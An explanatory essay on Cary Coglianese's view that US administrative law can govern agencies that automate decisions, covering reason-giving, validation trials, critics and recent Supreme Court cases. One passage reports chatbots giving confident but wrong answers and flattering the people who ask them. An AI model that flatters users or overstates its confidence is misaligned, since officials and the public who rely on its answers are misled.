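# Cary Coglianese on administrative law in the automated state

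## Coglianese's argument and the law behind it

Cary Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania who studies regulation. Since 2017 he has argued that United States administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules and decide individual cases and how courts review them, can accommodate agencies that hand many of their decisions to software. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) is his most compact statement of the argument. He expects such agencies to be more expert and easier to hold to account than today's, but worries that they will be less empathetic.

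### Agencies and the law that governs them

Agencies do most of the everyday work of American government. They write rules that have the force of law, and they grant licenses, make payments and rule on claims. Lawyers call writing rules "rulemaking" and deciding individual cases "adjudication." Caseloads can be large, with the Social Security Administration handling as many as 2.5 million claims for disability benefits a year.

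There are competing accounts of why Congress gave agencies so much power. In the traditional one, which Tushnet (2021) sketches for non-specialists in *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century*, reformers of the late nineteenth century concluded that courts and legislatures could not cope with railroads, crowded cities and dangerous workplaces. Judges saw only the cases that people brought, and legislators moved slowly and lacked technical knowledge. Reformers expected agencies staffed by professionals to do better, so Congress named a field of concern and left the details to the agencies. Historians have since found similar arrangements going back to the early republic. By the 1930s the New Deal had added more agencies, each with its own body of law. Critics wanted uniform rules, and many also wanted to restrain the new agencies. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed one bill that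 he saw as an attack on the New Deal, and Congress eventually passed a compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946.

The APA sets the procedures of federal agencies and the standards by which courts review them. For most important rules, an agency must publish a proposal, let the public comment, and explain its final decision. Some proposals draw thousands of comments. At a July 2026 panel covered by Government Executive (2026), Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them apart and sort the pieces by topic, a job that language software now does quickly. If someone sues, the court applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test and sets aside the agency's action if it lacks reasoned support. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, observes that in practice the act makes policymakers write out their reasoning, which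 takes time and can be hard.

The Constitution also requires procedural due process, meaning fair procedure before government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court has counted some welfare benefits as property for this purpose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that officials must offer welfare recipients an oral hearing with a neutral decision-maker before cutting off their payments.

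All of this law developed around human officials, who can be lazy, biased, captured by an industry or mistaken. For almost a decade, Coglianese has studied whether it still works when software replaces the official.

### From "Regulating by Robot" to the essay

Coglianese came to the question as a specialist in regulation, not computing. He spent a dozen years at Harvard's Kennedy School before moving to the University of Pennsylvania, where he is the founding director of the Penn Program on Regulation. The university's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, in *Cary Coglianese*, credits him with more than 300 articles, chapters and reports on subjects from climate policy to public participation in rulemaking.

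His first full treatment of machine learning was a long law review article with David Lehr, then a research affiliate of the Penn program. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, asked whether an agency could let algorithms decide cases, or even choose among possible rules, without breaking existing law. They checked the idea against four doctrines:

- nondelegation, which limits how far Congress may give its lawmaking power to others;
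- due process;
- antidiscrimination, meaning here the constitutional guarantee of equal protection;
- transparency, which takes in the duties to give reasons and to disclose information.

They answered that machine learning, properly understood, fits comfortably within all four. They did not think legality settled the matter, since an agency can use a lawful tool badly, and they recommended an attitude of "measured optimism".

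In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a short summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Coglianese and Lehr also urged officials to keep open ways to "engage empathically with the public". They gave the idea one sentence near the end, but it became the central point of Coglianese's essay on the automated state four years later.

Coglianese wrote *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (2020) for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work and in which he has held several posts. He treats human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, and not a very good one. Officials tire, forget, and give too much weight to the first number they hear, and committees add errors of their own. He therefore argues that an agency should compare software with the officials it actually has, not with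 an ideal decision-maker. He also sets preconditions for using machine learning. The task should recur, it should have a precisely specified goal for the algorithm to optimize, and there should be plenty of data.

Coglianese makes this comparison throughout his later work, and it is fair to insist on it. But the comparison needs evidence about the particular task. A list of human biases shows that officials' decisions could be improved, which is a good reason to test an automated system but doesn't prove that it will do better.

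The essay appeared in the Summer 2021 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Mark Tushnet, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, edited the issue around presidential adviser Stephen Bannon's phrase "deconstructing the administrative state". Tushnet sorted the possible responses into deconstruction, in which Congress would write detailed rules itself; tweaking of existing doctrine; and reconstruction along new lines. He put Coglianese under reconstruction, together with Bernard Bell, who wrote the issue's other essay on automation. The label suits Coglianese only in part, because he foresees a government with very different machinery but would leave the law nearly as it stands.

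Coglianese has restated the argument several times since. In *Empathy in an Automated State*, Coglianese (2022) called for giving government a human touch as its use of AI grows. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023), which Pennsylvania's repository dates to November 16, 2023, is chapter 9 of *Money, Power, and AI*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023). In the chapter's first note, Coglianese describes it as a modified and edited version of the *Daedalus* essay. The changes are light, such as often replacing "machine learning algorithms" with "AI and ADM tools", where ADM means automated decision-making. *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024) is a shorter restatement in much the same words, published in The Regulatory Review, an online publication that Coglianese created. The later versions show that he still held the view, but they are not independent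 support for it.

In more recent comments, Coglianese distinguishes between kinds of AI. According to Government Executive (2025), he maintained at a July 2025 event that government uses AI too little, but doubted how well informed some large language models are. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and answer questions in prose. By March 2026, in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, he was warning that they give confident answers that may contain errors or simply flatter the person asking. The 2021 essay is about a narrower category of systems, which an agency builds to make one kind of prediction and tests on that prediction.

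### How machine learning differs from older statistics

Agencies have used statistics for a long time, and courts are used to it. In ordinary regression an analyst begins by writing down an equation. Suppose she wants to predict how many months an injured worker will be off the job. She might choose two variables, age and severity of injury, and write:

months = a + (b × age) + (c × severity)

The computer then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit past cases. If b is 0.1, then among people with equally severe injuries, each extra year of age goes with an extra tenth of a month off work. Anyone can read that number and argue with it. If the equation describes well how recovery works, the analyst may also say that age *causes* slower recovery.

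In machine learning, people choose the data and the objective, but the software determines how to combine the inputs. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of software that postal services use to read handwritten digits. Its objective is to identify as many digits correctly as possible. The algorithm goes through a large set of labeled examples repeatedly, trying out mathematical descriptions of the shapes and keeping those that lower its error rate. It may come to treat a semicircle at the top as a sign of a 2.

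Nobody can easily tell how a machine-learning system reaches its results, which is why people call such systems black boxes. One common method, the random forest, builds thousands of decision trees and averages their predictions. An analyst can read any single tree but will learn almost nothing about the forest from it. The results also do not support claims about causes. If an algorithm forecasts fewer crimes by older people, it does not follow that age reduces crime.

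Machine learning gives up the readable equation but gains accuracy, especially where nobody knows enough to write a good equation. Coglianese and Lehr make the contrast with regression a little sharper than it is in practice, since, as they acknowledge, analysts also use regression purely for prediction. But the difference matters in law because officials usually defend a decision with a causal claim, such as that a rule will reduce a particular harm, and machine learning does not supply one.

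### The automated state

Most people already deal with government online, for example to apply for unemployment benefits or file a complaint. Coglianese calls this the front end. Officials usually still make the decisions at the back end. He uses "the automated state" to mean a government in which digital systems do much of that work too, and in 2021 he thought it might be only a few decades away.

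Coglianese's main example is disability benefits. Today a person examines the claimant's file and judges whether the claimant qualifies. In the system he imagines, software would import the claimant's electronic medical records, and a machine learning model would use them to estimate the probability that the claimant qualifies. The claimant would get the benefit if that probability met a threshold the agency had set in advance.

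People would still make important choices in such a system, but they would make them earlier and for everyone at once. They would have to set the threshold. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent would lead the agency to pay fewer people who do not qualify but turn away more who do. They would also have to decide what the model should predict. A model trained on past awards would estimate how earlier officials would have ruled, which is not quite the same as whether the claimant can work.

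The Social Security Administration had nothing like this running when Coglianese wrote. It used automated tools to help its appeals judges maintain the quality of decisions. His other American examples are mostly as modest: cities use algorithms to choose which restaurants or buildings to inspect, the Internal Revenue Service to look for signs of fraud, and states to help award Medicaid. In most of them, he notes, officials remain involved to some extent. The examples show agencies getting used to algorithms, but only a few come close to replacing an official's judgment about a person.

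Coglianese's fuller example is Estonia, which keeps medical, employment and financial records in digital form and links them through a system called X-Road, so that any organization entitled to a record can get it at once. Estonians can vote, file their taxes and apply for loans without dealing with an official. He cites an estimate that automation saves the country 2 percent of its GDP every year, and adds that Estonia is exploring an automated "judge" for small claims.

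The Estonian automated judge in Coglianese's chapter never existed. His source was a *Wired* article of March 2019. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, which retold the story, justice officials had asked the country's chief data officer for a system to decide claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that there had been any such project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did hope to automate the order-for-payment procedure, a simple process with few steps that about half of Estonia's civil cases go through. The denial is dated February 2022, 21 months before Coglianese's chapter came out with the automated judge still in it.

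Estonia has since partly adopted the more modest approach. By March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), software was preparing payment orders for claims of up to €8,000 from information supplied by the parties, and creditors could enforce those orders like judgments. People still decided whether the court had jurisdiction and made sure that the documents were properly served. For more advanced uses of AI, the country's court plan for 2024 to 2030 leaves final responsibility with judges. Back-end automation therefore does produce legally binding orders in small Estonian money claims, but it works because the procedure is standard and requires little judgment. Estonia is much weaker evidence that software can decide whether a sick person can hold a job, which is a different sort of task.

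### Three claims

Coglianese's essay makes three main claims. Existing administrative law, with little or no change, is enough to govern agencies that automate responsibly. Automation can serve that law's aims of expert decisions and democratic accountability better than human officials do. An automated state may lack empathy, which current law does almost nothing to protect, so courts should consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision.

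Coglianese's argument depends heavily on the word "responsibly," which he uses to describe systems that agencies have properly trained, audited and validated, and that follow what the legislature asked for. His argument does not support agencies that skip those steps, and one can accept his reading of the law while doubting that many agencies will take them.

The claims also need different kinds of support. Precedent can help show whether existing law is enough, since that depends on what judges will accept as an explanation. Showing that software serves the law's aims better than officials do requires results for each task. The worry about empathy would remain even if the software never made a mistake, because a claimant may get the right answer from a machine without anyone having listened to her.

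## Giving reasons for a decision made by an algorithm

An agency that denies a claim or issues a rule may have to defend its reasons in court, which is harder when a black-box algorithm made the decision. Coglianese thinks this problem is manageable because courts require less explanation from agencies than people tend to assume.

### The argument from existing law

Coglianese's argument starts from how little explanation the law requires of agencies. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr 2019) collects the precedents. A court applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test will uphold a poorly explained decision if it can reasonably work out how the agency reached it. Judges read the reasons the agency gave and do not normally question officials about their thinking. The law professor Adrian Vermeule counted 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court applied the test,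 and the agency won more than 90 percent of them.

The law also lets agencies rely on machines. Suppose an inspector fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm. The agency has to show that her thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, but nobody expects her to explain how it works. Coglianese thinks a learned algorithm is another instrument of this kind. An agency using one would describe the type of algorithm, disclose its objective, and show that it meets that objective at least as well as the current process does.

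Finally, courts defer to agencies on technical matters. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science." In *Marsh* (1989), a dispute over a dam in Oregon, it told them to respect an agency's informed discretion when a decision requires a high degree of technical skill. (Coglianese dates *Marsh* to 2011 in his notes.) Designing and testing a learning algorithm takes a lot of technical skill, so he expects judges to defer there too.

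In the *Baltimore Gas* sentence, the Court contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact." Coglianese and Lehr quote this limit, but the essay leaves it out. Whether a particular claimant can still do her old job looks more like a finding of fact. The precedent therefore gives better protection to an agency's choice and testing of a model than to the model's conclusion about one person.

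Agencies do not always win, however. In *State Farm*, decided the same month as *Baltimore Gas*, the Court set aside the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Under *State Farm*, an agency loses if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Coglianese accepts that an automated agency would still have to explain what its system is for and how it generally works, show that it considered the main design options, and probably prove through audits and validation that the system does what the agency intended. Coglianese and Lehr add that choosing an objective involves trade-offs, and that the agency must defend them as policy and respond to public comments on them.

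Their article also distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what government holds, such as source code and training data. "Reasoned" transparency means that government explains why it acted. Fishbowl problems often come from contractors' trade secrets, and agencies can fix many of them by writing better contracts. The black box is a problem for reasoned transparency, because an agency could publish all its code without anyone being able to explain in plain language how the model works.

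Coglianese and his coauthor cite *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011) as evidence that courts will accept something less than that. In that case, a federal judge upheld the government's decision to list the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered. The agency had run more than 10,000 trials of its population models, and the version it judged most realistic gave a 26 percent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it picked that version. The judge pointed to peer review and to the model's fit with past whale counts, and observed that nobody had offered a better method. An agency could produce the same kinds of evidence for a black-box algorithm. But scientists had chosen the variables in the whale models, so anyone could have found out what each variable did. The case is therefore good evidence of how closely judges examine an agency's model, but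 weaker evidence of what they would do if nobody could interpret the model.

### A validation trial with invented numbers

So a lot depends on validation. In a note to his essay, Coglianese sketches how an agency might validate a system before using it to replace human decisions. The agency would have its officials and the system decide the same randomly selected cases, and could ask a panel of experts to examine the cases where the decisions differ.

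In an invented example, officials and the system each grant or deny the same 1,000 claims. They disagree on 150. The panel sides with the system in 90 of those and with the officials in 60. If the panel is right, the system made 30 fewer errors than the officials in the disputed cases, 60 rather than 90. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 54 fewer errors per 1,000 claims.

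The trial does not reveal how often either of them is wrong overall, because the panel never looks at the 850 claims on which they agree. Call the number of shared errors *s*. Then:

officials' error rate = (90 + *s*) / 1,000

system's error rate = (60 + *s*) / 1,000

If *s* is 0, the rates are 9 and 6 percent, and the system has removed a third of the errors. If *s* is 200, they are 29 and 26 percent, and the agency has a large problem that automation barely reduces. Shared errors are especially likely if the system learned from the officials' own past decisions, since it will have learned their mistakes too. The agency could estimate *s* with little extra work by having the panel also review, say, 100 of the 850 agreed cases. If the panel found 8 wrong, the estimate would be about 68 shared errors.

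A lower total can also hide a change in who bears the errors. Suppose the disputed cases break down like this:

| | Wrongly denied | Wrongly paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| System | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The system makes fewer errors than the current process but turns away five more people who qualify. An agency might defend that tradeoff, but under *State Farm* it would have to notice it and give reasons for it, and greater accuracy alone would not be a sufficient reason.

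### How far the thermometer analogy goes

Courts care more about whether an instrument is reliable than about how it works, and in that respect the analogy between algorithms and instruments is sound. It suits software that reads handwritten postal codes, because people can look at the envelope and agree on the digit.

The thermometer comparison suits disability claims less well. Temperature exists independently of the law, and a food processor who doubts the inspector's reading can take another with her own thermometer. A claimant has no instrument for checking her entitlement. The best available check is a panel of people applying the same legal standard, and sensible panelists will sometimes disagree. A thermometer also supplies only one fact, to which the inspector applies a rule that everybody can read, whereas the benefits system Coglianese imagines would go straight to the conclusion.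 Finally, a thermometer that is accurate in one kitchen will usually be accurate in the next, but a model can do well on average and badly on an illness that rarely appears in its training data.

An agency can deal with the last difficulty by testing its model separately on different kinds of claim. The other difficulties are harder to resolve by testing, because they come from using the model to settle a legal question.

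### Bell's objections

Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, is much less hopeful in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers* (2021), published in the same issue of *Daedalus*. He agrees that learning algorithms predict well and that many agency decisions are essentially predictions. But he thinks agencies will run into trouble in court because the algorithms are opaque and often rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense.

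Bell imagines an agency whose algorithm finds that accidents among long-haul truck drivers correlate with credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. If the agency wrote those traits into a licensing rule, he expects that a court would strike it down unless the agency could show an intuitive or causal link to dangerous driving. The rule would give drivers a reason to improve their credit instead of their driving. Public commenters would have little reasoning to dispute, since the agency itself would not know why the correlation held.

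Coglianese and Lehr disagree, saying that intuitive relevance is "not at all required to justify administrative decisions." Neither side could cite a ruling on a rule like this. Bell's prediction seems more likely to be right for rules, because courts look for a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice, and a mere correlation with credit scores is a weak one even when it predicts accidents.

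Bell also has a useful precedent in *Allentown Mack* (1998). The National Labor Relations Board had announced that an employer could refuse to bargain with a union if it reasonably doubted that most workers still supported it. In practice the board demanded proof that the union had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that an agency does this when it uses a learned algorithm, because it announces the legal test while the model consistently applies a different, unwritten one. An agency could answer that the model's objective is the legal test, and that any departure from it is an error of the kind counted in a validation trial. That is a good answer if it is true, but it fails for a model whose real objective is to reproduce past awards.

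Bell's third worry is about judging people individually. Suppose someone's computer has a blue screensaver 90 percent of the time, and a witness saw the screen at 9:33 last night. One should ask the witness what color it was then, rather than rely on the 90 percent figure. Many cases before agencies depend on disputed past events, such as what a manager said to an employee, and correlations are a poor way to settle them. This objection is weaker against forecasts, which are mostly what Coglianese wants to automate.

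Suppose an agency tells an unsuccessful applicant that its system is right 94 percent of the time. This tells her that the decision in her case is probably right, but not what in her file counted against her or what she could submit to change the result. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court said that the decision-maker should state reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full opinion.

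Coglianese and Lehr agree that she should get more than an accuracy figure. They would give her the data the agency holds about her, the system's error rates on test cases, and verification that the program ran correctly in her case. She can use these to challenge a wrong entry in her medical record, but not the weight the model gave to a correct one.

They hope that technical methods will narrow this gap. In their example, a model classifies a pilot as unfit to fly. Dropping age from the model would raise its errors across all applicants by 30 percent, so age matters in general. But when analysts scramble only this pilot's age, the prediction changes just 5 percent of the time, so age probably did not decide her case. This second result is closer to what she wants to know. They conceded in 2019 that statisticians had yet to test many of these methods rigorously. Even a perfect method would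 show only which facts affected the prediction, and someone would still have to explain to her why those facts should matter under the statute.

Their other reply is that courts don't look inside officials' minds either, so courts have little reason to insist on looking inside an algorithm. But an official has to give written reasons, which a judge can compare with the file. The comparison therefore works only if the agency supplies a written justification from a source other than the algorithm. For Coglianese, that justification is the case for the system as a whole. This may well satisfy a court reviewing the agency's decision to adopt the system, but it is a much less satisfying answer to a person affected by a particular decision.

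### Chatbots and one-off choices

The validation argument depends on the task being repeated, but by early 2026 officials were also putting policy questions to chatbots. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese compared chatbots to taxi drivers who have a confident answer to everything. He asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its limit on ozone in outdoor air, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. Coglianese says the head of the EPA could not cite that answer as the basis for a new rule. The agency would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives (including leaving the limit alone) and explain its choice, much as it does now.

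Coglianese also described a real case, in which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked a language model which contracts in the veterans' health system were not "directly supporting patient care." They treated the contracts it listed as candidates for cancellation. Those contracts included some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says."

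Some of Coglianese's criticisms will become outdated. As an example of overconfidence, he says Google's Gemini reported that Georgia had won the 2026 Sugar Bowl before the game had started, and Georgia then lost. Mistakes like that are getting rarer. His complaint that chatbots predict words instead of comparing the consequences of different policies is also specific to a stage of the technology. A system that gathered the health studies, modeled several ozone limits and estimated the effects of each would produce the analysis he found missing, and the agency could defend that analysis on its merits. When The Regulatory Review republished the post in March, he extended the warning to "emerging agentic AI tools," meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

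Coglianese's other point holds however good the models are. The EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so there aren't enough ozone decisions for a panel to review and measure an error rate. Some parts of the decision can be scored for accuracy, such as forecasts of ozone levels or hospital admissions. But the choice of 60 parts per billion over 70 also depends on how much risk and cost people should bear, and there is no set of correct answers to score that judgment against.

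The post also makes a much bolder claim in the other direction. Coglianese writes that if validation has shown a tool to be superior, an agency's deliberate failure to use it "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious." He cites no case, and "almost certainly" is too strong. Courts that defer to an agency when it adopts a model should also defer when it declines to, provided it gives a sensible reason such as cost, security or the kind of shift toward wrongful denials in the table above. Coglianese and Lehr note that courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to start a rulemaking. An agency would be in real danger in the narrower case where it ran a trial, got a clear result and then ignored it without explanation.

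### When AI drafts the rule

Besides using language models to review contracts, DOGE proposed in summer 2025 to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, saving 93 percent of the labor. Ascher and Lewis recount in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. The large number of rescissions expected had not happened when they wrote, and DOGE has since disbanded. But the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to have Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or seconds. According to Harvard Law School's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the Treasury had by April 2026 reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

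Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, think existing law requires an agency that uses a language model in rulemaking to explain, at a minimum, why it chose that model, how it prompted it, how it validated the output and why it trusts the result. Coglianese wants much the same thing. But Ascher and Lewis argue that the APA also requires people to weigh the evidence, consider the comments and keep an open mind. Both posts quote an old statement by a federal appeals court that responsibility for policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer." Coglianese takes this to mean that validation can be enough, while Ascher and Lewis think it requires officials to do some of the thinking.

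In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida gives a practical reason to prefer the second reading. An official who has to write a reply to a critic sometimes discovers that the critic is right. A model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will do so even when a critic is right, and the published reply may look more thorough than usual. She would require agencies to disclose their use of AI, perhaps including the prompts. That requirement seems modest, since without disclosure a court may have no way of knowing there is anything to review.

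Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would change the law rather than stretch existing rules to cover AI. He doubts that agencies should translate AI outputs into conventional reasons, because the translation may be plausible but unrelated to what produced the output. Under his "deference to audit," an agency would file a dossier on each system covering its purpose, data, error rates for different groups, stress tests, monitoring and changes over time, and would obtain independent verification. Courts would then presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, but challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

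This would improve on Coglianese's trial because someone other than the agency would check the work, and the checking would continue after the system went into use. It would cost more, and Caputo admits that if auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, his proposal becomes one more layer of paperwork. It would also do little for an applicant who wants to know why she lost, because the dossier would list whatever explanations a system can produce without requiring good ones.

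### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Coglianese wrote his essay while *Chevron* (1984) still required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judge would have read it differently. He called *Chevron*'s future "uncertain at best," and the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court also said that the APA still mandates deferential review of policymaking and factfinding, so the ruling did not overturn *Baltimore Gas* or *Marsh*.

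An agency that writes an objective for an algorithm is interpreting a statute. If Congress says to pay people who cannot work, someone has to turn "cannot work" into a quantity that a model can predict. A court could defer to the agency on how accurately the model predicts that quantity, but not on whether it is the right quantity to predict.

The Court has, if anything, become more deferential to agencies' technical judgments. In *Seven County* (2025), it approved the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that the majority wrote that the central principle of judicial review in such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference." Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the majority extended the deference *Baltimore Gas* gave to scientific predictions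 to almost every choice an agency makes in an environmental review. However, the case concerned a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects, and the Columbia analysis suggests that ordinary review still applies where a flawed study undermines the agency's reasons for its decision. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Court threw out a ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had acted arbitrarily in refusing to authorize flavored vaping products.

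In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), by contrast, the Court voted five to four to block an EPA plan on ozone pollution while litigation continued, because the agency had probably failed to explain why the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. The Court found a gap in the EPA's reasoning but did not dispute its science, and an agency with a well-validated model could leave the same kind of gap.

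The boundary between law and technical judgment remains unsettled. In June 2026 the Court set aside a ruling on efficiency standards for gas appliances and sent the case back, after the government conceded that the lower court had made a mistake. The Court did not decide whether judges may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts, which was one question in the case according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*. *SCOTUS's GVR in American Gas*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, notes that it is also unclear how much weight judges should give to a legal interpretation that rests on facts within an agency's expertise. An agency's choice of what its model should predict would often be such an interpretation.

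## Holding automated agencies accountable

Congress cannot decide disability claims itself. It passes a statute and relies on an agency, whose leaders rely in turn on thousands of employees. At each step, the people giving instructions know less about the work than the people doing it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent may do as little as she can get away with (shirking), follow her own idea of what the program is for (drift), or come to favor the industry she regulates (capture). Much of administrative law exists to limit these problems. Requiring agencies to take public comment and give written reasons, for example, makes it harder for officials to replace the legislature's aims with their own.

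Coglianese thinks automation could remove much of the problem at its source, because software has no career to advance and no friends in the industry. It optimizes the objective its designers wrote, and it does so in every office. He calls automated administration "something of an apotheosis" of the principles behind administrative law.

The constitutional worry is that Congress may not delegate its power to just anyone. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr ask whether the Constitution allows an algorithm to exercise delegated power, and whether a particular statute allows the agency to delegate a decision to one. On the first question, they argue that courts have been most suspicious of delegation to private parties, who may use public power for their own benefit, whereas an algorithm has no interests of its own. The answer to the second depends on the wording of each statute.

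Coglianese attaches conditions to all this:

- the people who design the system must answer to the public;
- its objective must fit the statute and must not serve the designers' own interests;
- the agency must train, test and audit it properly.

Under these conditions the principal-agent problem shrinks but remains, because the designers are agents too. There are fewer of them to watch, but each has more power. A company that wants lenient treatment from a thousand inspectors has to win over many people, but if software chooses whom to inspect, the company may need to influence only the team that sets the software's objective.

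### Writing the goal down

When Congress delegates power, the Constitution requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass, since the Supreme Court has upheld statutes that tell agencies to act in the "public interest." But that phrase is too vague to train a model on, so Coglianese expects the need for a precise objective to create demand for clearer statutes, perhaps more than a judicial revival of the nondelegation doctrine would.

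The invented validation trial above shows what writing down a goal involves. In the disputed cases, officials made 45 wrongful denials and 45 wrongful payments, while the system made 50 and 10. Let *c* be the number of wrongful payments that would be as bad as one wrongful denial. The total harm is then:

officials: 45*c* + 45

system: 50*c* + 10

The system does less harm than the officials whenever *c* is below 7. Someone who thinks turning away a sick person is ten times as bad as paying a healthy one should keep the officials.

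The designers of an algorithm have to choose a value for *c*, which officials who decide claims one at a time never have to state. A designer who simply minimizes the number of errors has set *c* to 1 by default. Having to choose a value improves accountability because an agency can publish it and people can argue about it. But Congress won't necessarily supply the value. Legislators often leave a statute vague because they can't agree on anything more exact, and an agency that needs a number can pick one itself. Coglianese says only that automation "could very well" lead to clearer statutes, and his essay gives no example of a legislature that responded this way.

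Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, objects that agencies cannot delegate value choices to machines, and that keeping a "human in the loop" to approve the output is not enough. Coglianese could reply that people do make the value choice in his system when they choose *c*, and that they make it more openly than they do now. That is a good answer for choices the designers know they are making, but a weaker one for choices buried in the data, such as which years of past decisions to learn from. Dooling's point about the human in the loop is less of a problem for him, because he relies on testing the system rather than on an official who approves each result. His taxi-driver post puts him fairly close to Dooling on one-off policy decisions.

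### Who builds the system and who checks it

Private companies often design the automated systems that governments use. In *Access to Algorithms* (2020), the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba describes governments that buy these systems and then refuse to explain them, saying the method belongs to the vendor. She argues that freedom-of-information laws and the First Amendment give the public a stronger claim to this information than people had realized.

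Besides calling for better contracts, Coglianese can reply that a system the agency cannot audit fails his conditions anyway. He could also point to *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report to the Administrative Conference that his essay cites. It found that agency staff had built slightly more than half of the federal AI tools it counted. But that survey came before chatbots. An agency that uses a commercial language model has no say in how the company trains it. The company may also replace the model after the agency has tested it, leaving the agency with test results for a model it no longer uses.

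David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote that report, takes what he calls a realist view, which starts from agencies' tight budgets, old computers and shortage of engineers. His work raises the question of whether anyone can make agencies act as responsibly as Coglianese's argument requires. He and Daniel Ho pointed out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) that many of these tools help agencies decide whom to investigate. Courts rarely review such decisions, so the duty to give reasons may never apply.

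Coglianese can answer that courts don't review an investigator's hunches either, and that a tool at least leaves something to test. Engstrom and Ho propose testing by "prospective benchmarking," in which an agency keeps sending a random share of cases to people after it adopts a system, and compares the results. This would make Coglianese's one-time trial permanent, which his theory allows. In practice, though, an agency that automates to save money will be tempted to cut spending on benchmarking as well.

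### Whether software counts as expertise

Coglianese also argues that automation makes government more expert. A system that improves the accuracy of decisions, he writes, "necessarily" promotes the law's goal of expertise. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), he and Alicia Lai compare automated systems, as he usually does, with the officials an agency actually has. They also advise administrators to plan for public controversy.

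The essay's best example is a model that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict which patients have a high risk of suicide. One of the department's psychiatrists said trained medical experts were "no good at it." That is a reason to prefer the model's predictions, but a prediction doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) evaluated the program in *JAMA Network Open* and found that it was associated with more contact with care and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but they did not show that it reduced deaths from suicide. The model also replaces very little of the clinicians' work, because clinicians use it to choose which records to look at and then decide what to do themselves. So it is decent evidence for using software to direct experts' attention but only weak evidence for replacing them.

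Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make a deeper objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argue that an agency undercuts the expertise that justifies its power when it hands its judgment to software that its own staff cannot explain. They still want agencies to use technology, but in ways that add to what their staff know.

Coglianese could reply that expertise means getting things right, and that choosing and testing a good instrument also takes expertise. Meteorologists did not become less expert when they began to rely on computer models. I think this reply works as long as the agency employs people who can tell when the system is wrong. His own validation trial needs them for its expert panel. If an agency automates disability claims and lets its experienced examiners go, in ten years it may have nobody qualified for the panel.

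### Equal protection

An accurate system can still treat racial groups unequally, especially if it learned from biased decisions. In 2021 Coglianese thought this might become the most prominent legal issue about automated systems, but he expected most systems to survive legal challenges over it. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a policy that burdens one group more than others does not violate equal protection unless the government intended to discriminate.

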